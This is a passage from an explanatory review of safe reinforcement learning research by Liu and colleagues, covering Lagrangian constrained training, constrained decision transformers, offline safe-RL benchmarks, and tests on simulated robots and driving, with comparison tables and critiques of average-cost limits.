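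The algorithm limits the average expected cost over a batch of states, so it doesn't limit the cost in each state either. With a limit of 3, a state with an expected cost of 5 is acceptable if another has a cost of 1. The appendix considers a version that solves for λ in each state separately, but says the batch version is preferable because the per-state version is slow and sensitive to errors in the critics.

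### Liu's later work on constrained training

Liu kept working on Lagrangian methods after CVPO. FSRL, his public library of safe RL algorithms, includes several of them alongside CVPO. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which he co-authored, aims to improve them for tasks with more than one cost limit. A robot might have one limit on collisions and another on speed, and the two can conflict or largely duplicate each other. The method keeps the Lagrangian framework and adjusts the training signals from the constraints to handle such cases.

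Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) also extended CVPO in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a single policy that takes the limit as an input. Most safe RL methods train a policy for one limit, so a new limit requires retraining. The paper's example is a car that could use one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

The method first gathers experience with several policies, each trained for a different limit. It then learns critics of the form Q(s, a | κ) = ψ(s, a)ᵀz(κ), where ψ describes the state and action and z depends only on the limit κ. These critics can estimate rewards and costs for limits not used in training. An E-step like CVPO's then computes the best action probabilities for many limits, and one network learns to reproduce them all. In the three-action example, changing the limit from 3 to 2.42 only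 requires re-solving for λ, which rises from 0.74 to 1.

The paper reports better safety and reward than its baselines across limits not used in training. Its error bound assumes that the critics split into these two parts, that z is close to a polynomial in κ, and that the new limit lies within the training range. If these assumptions hold, the designer can choose the limit at deployment, which is hard to do with a penalty weight fixed in the reward.

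### Independent tests

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compares CVPO with other methods on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. The table shows average results for CVPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a standard on-policy method, after 5 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Doggo and Ant are four-legged robots.

| Task | CVPO reward | CVPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
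|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Point Goal 2 | 2.0 | 22.6 | 2.0 | 33.7 |
| Point Push 1 | 10.4 | 25.8 | 4.4 | 24.2 |
| Point Button 1 | 10.1 | 53.6 | 3.7 | 33.6 |
| Car Goal 1 | 20.2 | 34.8 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 |
| Ant Goal 1 | 4.3 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 23.6 |

CVPO earned more reward on four of the seven tasks, and Latyshev and colleagues judge it better overall than the on-policy methods. But its average cost was over the limit on four tasks, compared with three for PPO-Lagrangian, and on Doggo it stayed safe but earned no reward. Its violation rate during training was 6% to 31% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. That is a much smaller advantage than the 2022 figure of 100 to 1,000 times, though it doesn't directly contradict that figure, which compares violations at equal reward.

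The test is limited because the researchers were promoting a rival method, the results vary a lot between runs, and CVPO might have done better with more tuning or longer training. Still, their method kept average costs between 0.3 and 5.4 on all seven tasks, and it trains its policy with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. It also plans ahead with a learned model, so the low costs aren't due to the multiplier alone, but they do show that a method can use a learned multiplier and still keep costs low.

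Plain Lagrangian training has also done better than one might expect from Liu's diagnosis. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods on eight tasks at two cost limits each, with ten seeds. Over the last 5% of training, the plain update's average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, and never by more than about 11%. With PID control, it exceeded the limit in 7. No method was consistently best, and the ranking could change when only the limit changed.

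The researchers tried only one PID configuration, without the derivative term, so this isn't a fair test of PID control. Its K_I was also 350 times smaller than the plain method's step size, so the multiplier may have reacted too slowly. Spoor and colleagues add that individual runs can break the limit even when the average is within it.

Most of their runs were on-policy. Off-policy learning, which worried Liu more, does seem harder. *SGPC* (2026) reports that off-policy Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate more around the limit as it tightens. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), such methods, with or without PID control, often violate constraints because their critics underestimate cost. A likely reason is that a learner seeking low-cost actions tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. CVPO's E-step favours actions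 with low estimated cost in the same way, so calculating λ exactly would not prevent this problem.

Feng's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, makes a broader criticism. Feng argues that CMDP methods often violate their constraints badly because every update pursues the highest possible reward. This pushes the policy to the cost limit, where small errors in the estimated cost can put it over. Feng proposes an algorithm that gives more weight to safety when a violation looks likely, and reports up to 99% fewer violations than leading methods at similar reward. The criticism seems to apply to CVPO as well, since the E-step in the three-action example used the whole limit of 3 and left no margin for error.

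Liu's idea of solving for the multiplier has held up better than the claim that CVPO reliably meets its limits. Yu and colleagues' 2026 method also calculates λ from each batch by minimising a convex function, with no step size for λ. It can start to penalise cost before the average reaches the limit, which gives it some of the margin that CVPO lacks. On a set of tasks with camera images, it earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within the limit.

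None of this makes training itself safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) started several methods from the same cautious policy and recorded the highest cost each reached during training. Of these methods, which included a standard Lagrangian one, only their own stayed within the limit on every task. Their method switches back to the cautious policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would exceed the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward without breaking the constraint. The guarantee depends on having a safe starting policy, which Wendl and colleagues obtained from a simulator or from recorded data.

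## What does Liu think safe RL needs before it can be used in cars and robots?

Liu proposes avoiding the danger of training by doing without trial and error. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that most safe RL researchers concentrate on the finished policy and ignore violations during training. A human supervisor or an automatic filter could block unsafe actions, but RL needs so much practice that this could be expensive, whereas large quantities of recorded driving data already exist. They add that it is hard to write a single reward for driving, because a good driver also has to respect traffic laws and the physical limits of the car.

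Recorded data makes a cost limit harder to enforce, though, because the learner has to estimate the cost of an untested policy from trips recorded under other policies. Liu and colleagues explain why errors matter more for cost than for reward. If every estimated return is 20% too low, the best policy still looks best. But the learner compares cost with a fixed limit, so an underestimate can let an unsafe policy pass, as it could in CVPO, and an overestimate can rule out a safe one. For example, if the limit is 10 and estimates are 20% too high, a policy with a true cost of 9 has an estimated cost of 10.8 and is rejected.

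A fixed penalty partly avoids this problem. If the cost estimates are all wrong by the same amount, every policy's penalised score shifts equally and the ranking stays the same. A proportional error has the same effect as changing the penalty weight, so it can still change the ranking.

### A budget that the user can change

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) avoids estimating a policy's cost. It treats control as sequence prediction, using the kind of neural network behind large language models. Each step of a recorded trip is labeled with the reward and cost still to come on that trip. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the recent history. At deployment, the user supplies a desired reward and a cost budget in place of the labels, and after each step the program subtracts from these the reward and cost received at that step.

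Suppose the delivery robot sets out with a desired reward of 80 and a budget of 10. It cuts through a hazard zone on the first step and stays clear on the second:

| Step | Desired reward | Cost budget | Reward received | Cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 78 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 9 | | |

For a more careful trip, the user starts with a budget of 5, and the network needs no retraining.

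The two requests can conflict. If no recorded trip earned 80 within a budget of 10, the network has no example to follow and may exceed the budget to pursue the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore add relabelled trips to the data. If the best recorded trip within the budget earned 60 at a cost of 8, they copy it and add 20 to its reward labels and 2 to its cost labels. This teaches the network to respond to a request for 80 within a budget of 10 by imitating the best safe trip on record.

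Across five simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the limit with the relabelled trips and 1.54 times without them. A plain decision transformer with an added cost label averaged 4.42 times the limit. Only CDT and safe-only imitation, which copies the recorded trips that stayed within the limit, met the limit on all five tasks, and CDT earned about 17% more reward than safe-only imitation. When the researchers varied the limit, CDT's cost rose and fell with it and stayed below it.

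CDT keeps cost separate from reward, as Liu's earlier papers recommend, but it doesn't solve a constrained optimization problem. The budget is only an input to the model, and nothing checks that the predicted action fits within it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee and that badly chosen targets can still make it perform worse. It also needs immediate feedback on reward and cost during deployment, so a robot that fails to detect that it has entered a hazard zone will continue with too large a budget.

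### The case for shared tests

In 2023 there was no public benchmark for offline safe RL methods. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and his co-authors argue that the standard offline datasets score only reward, and that this holds back safe RL in practice. They also complain that many earlier implementations, including the version of CPO used with Safety Gym, fell short of their own benchmarks, and that papers using this code understated how well the methods work.

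Liu and his coauthors released three packages: FSRL, which trains safe RL agents to generate data; DSRL, which contains the recorded data; and OSRL, which implements offline algorithms. The data covers 38 tasks and more than 75,000 runs in three simulators: Safety Gymnasium, the similar Bullet Safety Gym, which has shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They test each algorithm at three cost limits per task, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. They judge algorithms first on safety, then on reward, and then on the ability to handle unfamiliar conditions and misleading data.

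The table gives average reward, then average cost. Reward runs from about 0, the lowest seen on each task, to about 1, the highest. Cost is a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. BCQ-Lagrangian combines an offline learning method with a PID-controlled multiplier.

| Tasks | CDT | Safe-only imitation | BCQ-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 15 selected | 0.48, 1.01 | 0.27, 0.60 | 0.41, 2.88 |
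| Safety Gym, all 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.50, 3.29 |
| Bullet, 5 selected | 0.66, 1.08 | 0.48, 0.84 | 0.70, 3.70 |
| Bullet, all 8 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.74, 3.11 |
| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 0.34, 0.59 | 0.20, 1.20 | 0.51, 1.01 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.54, 2.05 |

Liu and his co-authors conclude that CDT generally earns more reward while maintaining safety. That is generous, since its average cost is slightly over the limit in two of the three simulators. If safety comes before reward, safe-only imitation does better in those two, although it's much simpler and has to discard the unsafe trips for each new limit. CDT also broke the limit on 9 of the 15 selected Safety Gym tasks, but very low costs on a few others brought its average down. Averaging over limits can hide violations too, since a policy whose cost is 1.4 times the tightest limit and 0.8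 times each of the other two scores 1.0.

Liu and his coauthors attribute the poor results of BCQ-Lagrangian and similar methods to errors in estimated cost, which can make a policy either too risky or too cautious. CPQ, which also relies on estimated cost, had both problems. It incurred more than 12 times the cost limit on one Safety Gym task, while in MetaDrive it incurred almost no cost but earned almost no reward.

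### What has overtaken CDT

Researchers still use these packages. *OSIL* (2026), on learning safe behaviour by imitation, compares its method with OSRL's version of CDT, and *CORMA* (2026) builds on CDT for tasks with several constraints. But newer methods do better than CDT on the benchmark, and the papers introducing them make useful criticisms of it.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CDT treats the cost budget like the desired reward, as a number to hit, when it should be a ceiling. A trip with a cost of 4 shows how to behave under a limit of 10, but CDT learns from it mainly as an example for a budget of 4. Su and colleagues discard unsafe trips and raise the cost labels of the rest, by 6 for this trip, so that every safe trip becomes an example for a budget of 10. Their method met the limit on 35 of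 the 38 tasks. But both steps depend on the limit, so a new limit seems to require retraining, which CDT was designed to avoid.

Requests can also fail because the recordings contain too few examples. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between the reward and cost a user requests and what the policy delivers. The bound loosens as the requested combination becomes rarer in the data, and it grows with the square of the trip's length. High reward at low cost may be one of these rare combinations. They address this partly by putting back into CDT a Lagrangian-style penalty whose weight adjusts during training.

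Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method, QPT, kept cost within a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks. In Safety Gym, QPT's average cost was 0.69 times the limit, compared with 2.73 times for CDT, although CDT got more reward. CDT's cost was much higher than in the 2023 tests, probably because the limit was tighter. In MetaDrive, both methods were within the limit on average, and QPT's reward was 0.71, compared with 0.42 for CDT.

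QPT trains the same kind of network as CDT, but adds a bonus for estimated reward and a penalty for estimated cost, with weights the designer chooses. At deployment, it generates several possible actions, drops those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. So it uses a penalty in training and a cost limit at deployment, which makes the choice between the two look less stark than in Liu's early papers.

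Hu and colleagues used each method's simulated test results to choose which configuration to report, which a designer with only recordings couldn't do. Their BCQ-Lagrangian figures for the four Button tasks are also identical to those from 2023, even though the limits differ, so some of the comparison figures may not come from new runs.

### Faulty sensors

The main benchmark results assume accurate sensor readings, which a real car won't always have. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that trained policies that were safe with accurate readings became unsafe when the readings were changed slightly, in ways chosen to do as much harm as possible. In theory, part of the reason is that the best safe policy has no margin for error when a problem has tempting policies, meaning unsafe ones that earn more reward.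 In such problems, the best safe policy uses up its whole cost allowance on average.

They tried two kinds of corruption, choosing the readings that lead to either the highest estimated cost or the highest estimated reward. The reward-seeking kind was often just as dangerous, because it pushes the robot towards tempting policies, and it is harder to notice because the robot still seems to be doing well. On one task, where a simulated car has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, it raised the car's average cost from 0.16 to 184 and its reward by about 11%.

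On the same task, training on corrupted readings kept the cost under attack close to zero, but the car earned about 10% less reward in normal conditions. On a task where the car drives in a circle, the loss of reward was about 40%. Liu and colleagues warn that this training could be expensive in the real world and unstable on complex problems. It also requires the robot to act on corrupted readings while it learns, which is the kind of danger offline learning is meant to avoid.

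These are worst-case errors. Random errors of the same size did much less damage on most tasks, so the results are better evidence about deliberate attacks and rare faults than about everyday sensor noise.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Liu also co-authored two studies of simulated driving. In one of them, *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) created 2,352 dangerous scenarios from eight typical pre-crash situations, such as another vehicle running a red light. They trained four driving agents in ordinary traffic and scored them on ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness. One agent's overall score fell from 0.830 in normal driving to 0.518 in the dangerous scenarios. The agent that scored best in normal driving scored worst in the dangerous scenarios.

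Part of the drop comes from how the scenarios were selected, because the researchers kept only those that made at least two of these four agents crash. The agents also learned from a reward with penalties for collisions, speeding and energy use. No agent had a cost limit, so the study doesn't show whether a limit would have helped. The researchers say track testing is still necessary before any real-world use.

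Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested methods with a cost limit. Their data came from 2,000 MetaDrive trips by rule-based drivers, some more aggressive than others. A collision or leaving the road added a cost of 1 and ended the trip, while driving above 40 km/h added a smaller cost at each step. The limit was 1 per trip. They tested the policies in traffic like that in the recordings and then in traffic 1.5 times as dense. A trip succeeded if the car arrived in time without crashing or leaving the road.

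| Method | Cost, similar traffic | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |

The researchers' own method, FUSION, predicts actions from a desired reward and a cost budget, as CDT does, but it also learns to predict what will happen next and to treat situations as similar if they have similar consequences. When the researchers removed the part that compares situations, success in denser traffic fell to 8%. BCQ-Lagrangian stayed within its limit in familiar traffic but far exceeded it in denser traffic, so a policy that satisfies a constraint in one setting may not do so in another. CPQ stayed within the limit in dense traffic by barely leaving the starting area.

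### What an average limit allows

The driving study limits average cost to 1, so a car can crash often and still meet the limit. A car that never speeds but crashes on nine trips out of ten has an average cost of 0.9. FUSION's cost in dense traffic was also 0.90, and 18% of its trips failed. BCQ-Lagrangian's cost of 6.22 must come mostly from speeding, because a crash ends the trip and adds only 1.

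The cost is a weighted sum of collisions, road departures and speeding, so someone has to decide how much speeding is as bad as a crash. This is the same weighting problem that Liu's papers criticize in penalties. Separate costs with separate limits would avoid it, and some of Liu's later work on constrained training moves in that direction.

Liu and his co-authors know that a limit on average cost is a weak safeguard. In the sensor study, they write that any violation could be fatal in the real world, but note that their result about the best policy's cost holds on average, not for each trip. The CDT paper lists zero violations among the goals that are still hard to achieve.

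The main alternative is a state-wise limit. Bai and colleagues describe FISOR, a method that uses the recordings to find the largest region in which the robot can stay safe, then seeks reward inside it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, FISOR went over the limit on 5 of the 38 tasks, compared with 15 for CDT. It usually earned less reward than CDT, although it earned more in MetaDrive. But on two tasks, FISOR's cost was about 12 times the limit. A stricter aim doesn't guarantee a safer policy if the learner must infer the safe region from limited data. Hu and colleagues measured total cost per trip, so their results don't show how often FISOR kept every state safe.

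### Real data and the remaining requirements

All the DSRL recordings come from simulators. Liu's team trained safe RL agents to do the driving by trial and error, with methods that include PID-Lagrangian control and CVPO. The agents still violated safety constraints, but only in simulation. The team also varied the cost limit during training and removed some trips with similar results, so the recordings cover a wide range of rewards and costs. A car company's logs would probably be quite different, with a lot of ordinary driving and very few crashes.

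The benchmark includes filters that imitate some of these defects. One removes the safe trips with the highest rewards, which usually led to policies with high reward and high cost in the Bullet tasks. Another makes some dangerous trips look safe and rewarding, which badly hurt CPQ's performance in Safety Gym. CDT performed well when a filter reduced the amount of data. These filters are useful stress tests, but they start from simulated trips. Liu and his co-authors ask other researchers in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* to contribute more diverse datasets, ideally from the real world.

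They also want learned policies that people can understand and certify as safe. None of Liu's methods is close to achieving this. Work on adjustable limits is further along, but they see substantial room for improvement even in CDT and similar methods.

They also list adaptation from a few samples, in which a policy trained on recordings adjusts safely to new surroundings after a little practice. This would be valuable because BCQ-Lagrangian's success rate fell in denser traffic. But practice on a real road is trial and error again, so the car would need some protection against violating safety constraints while it adapts.
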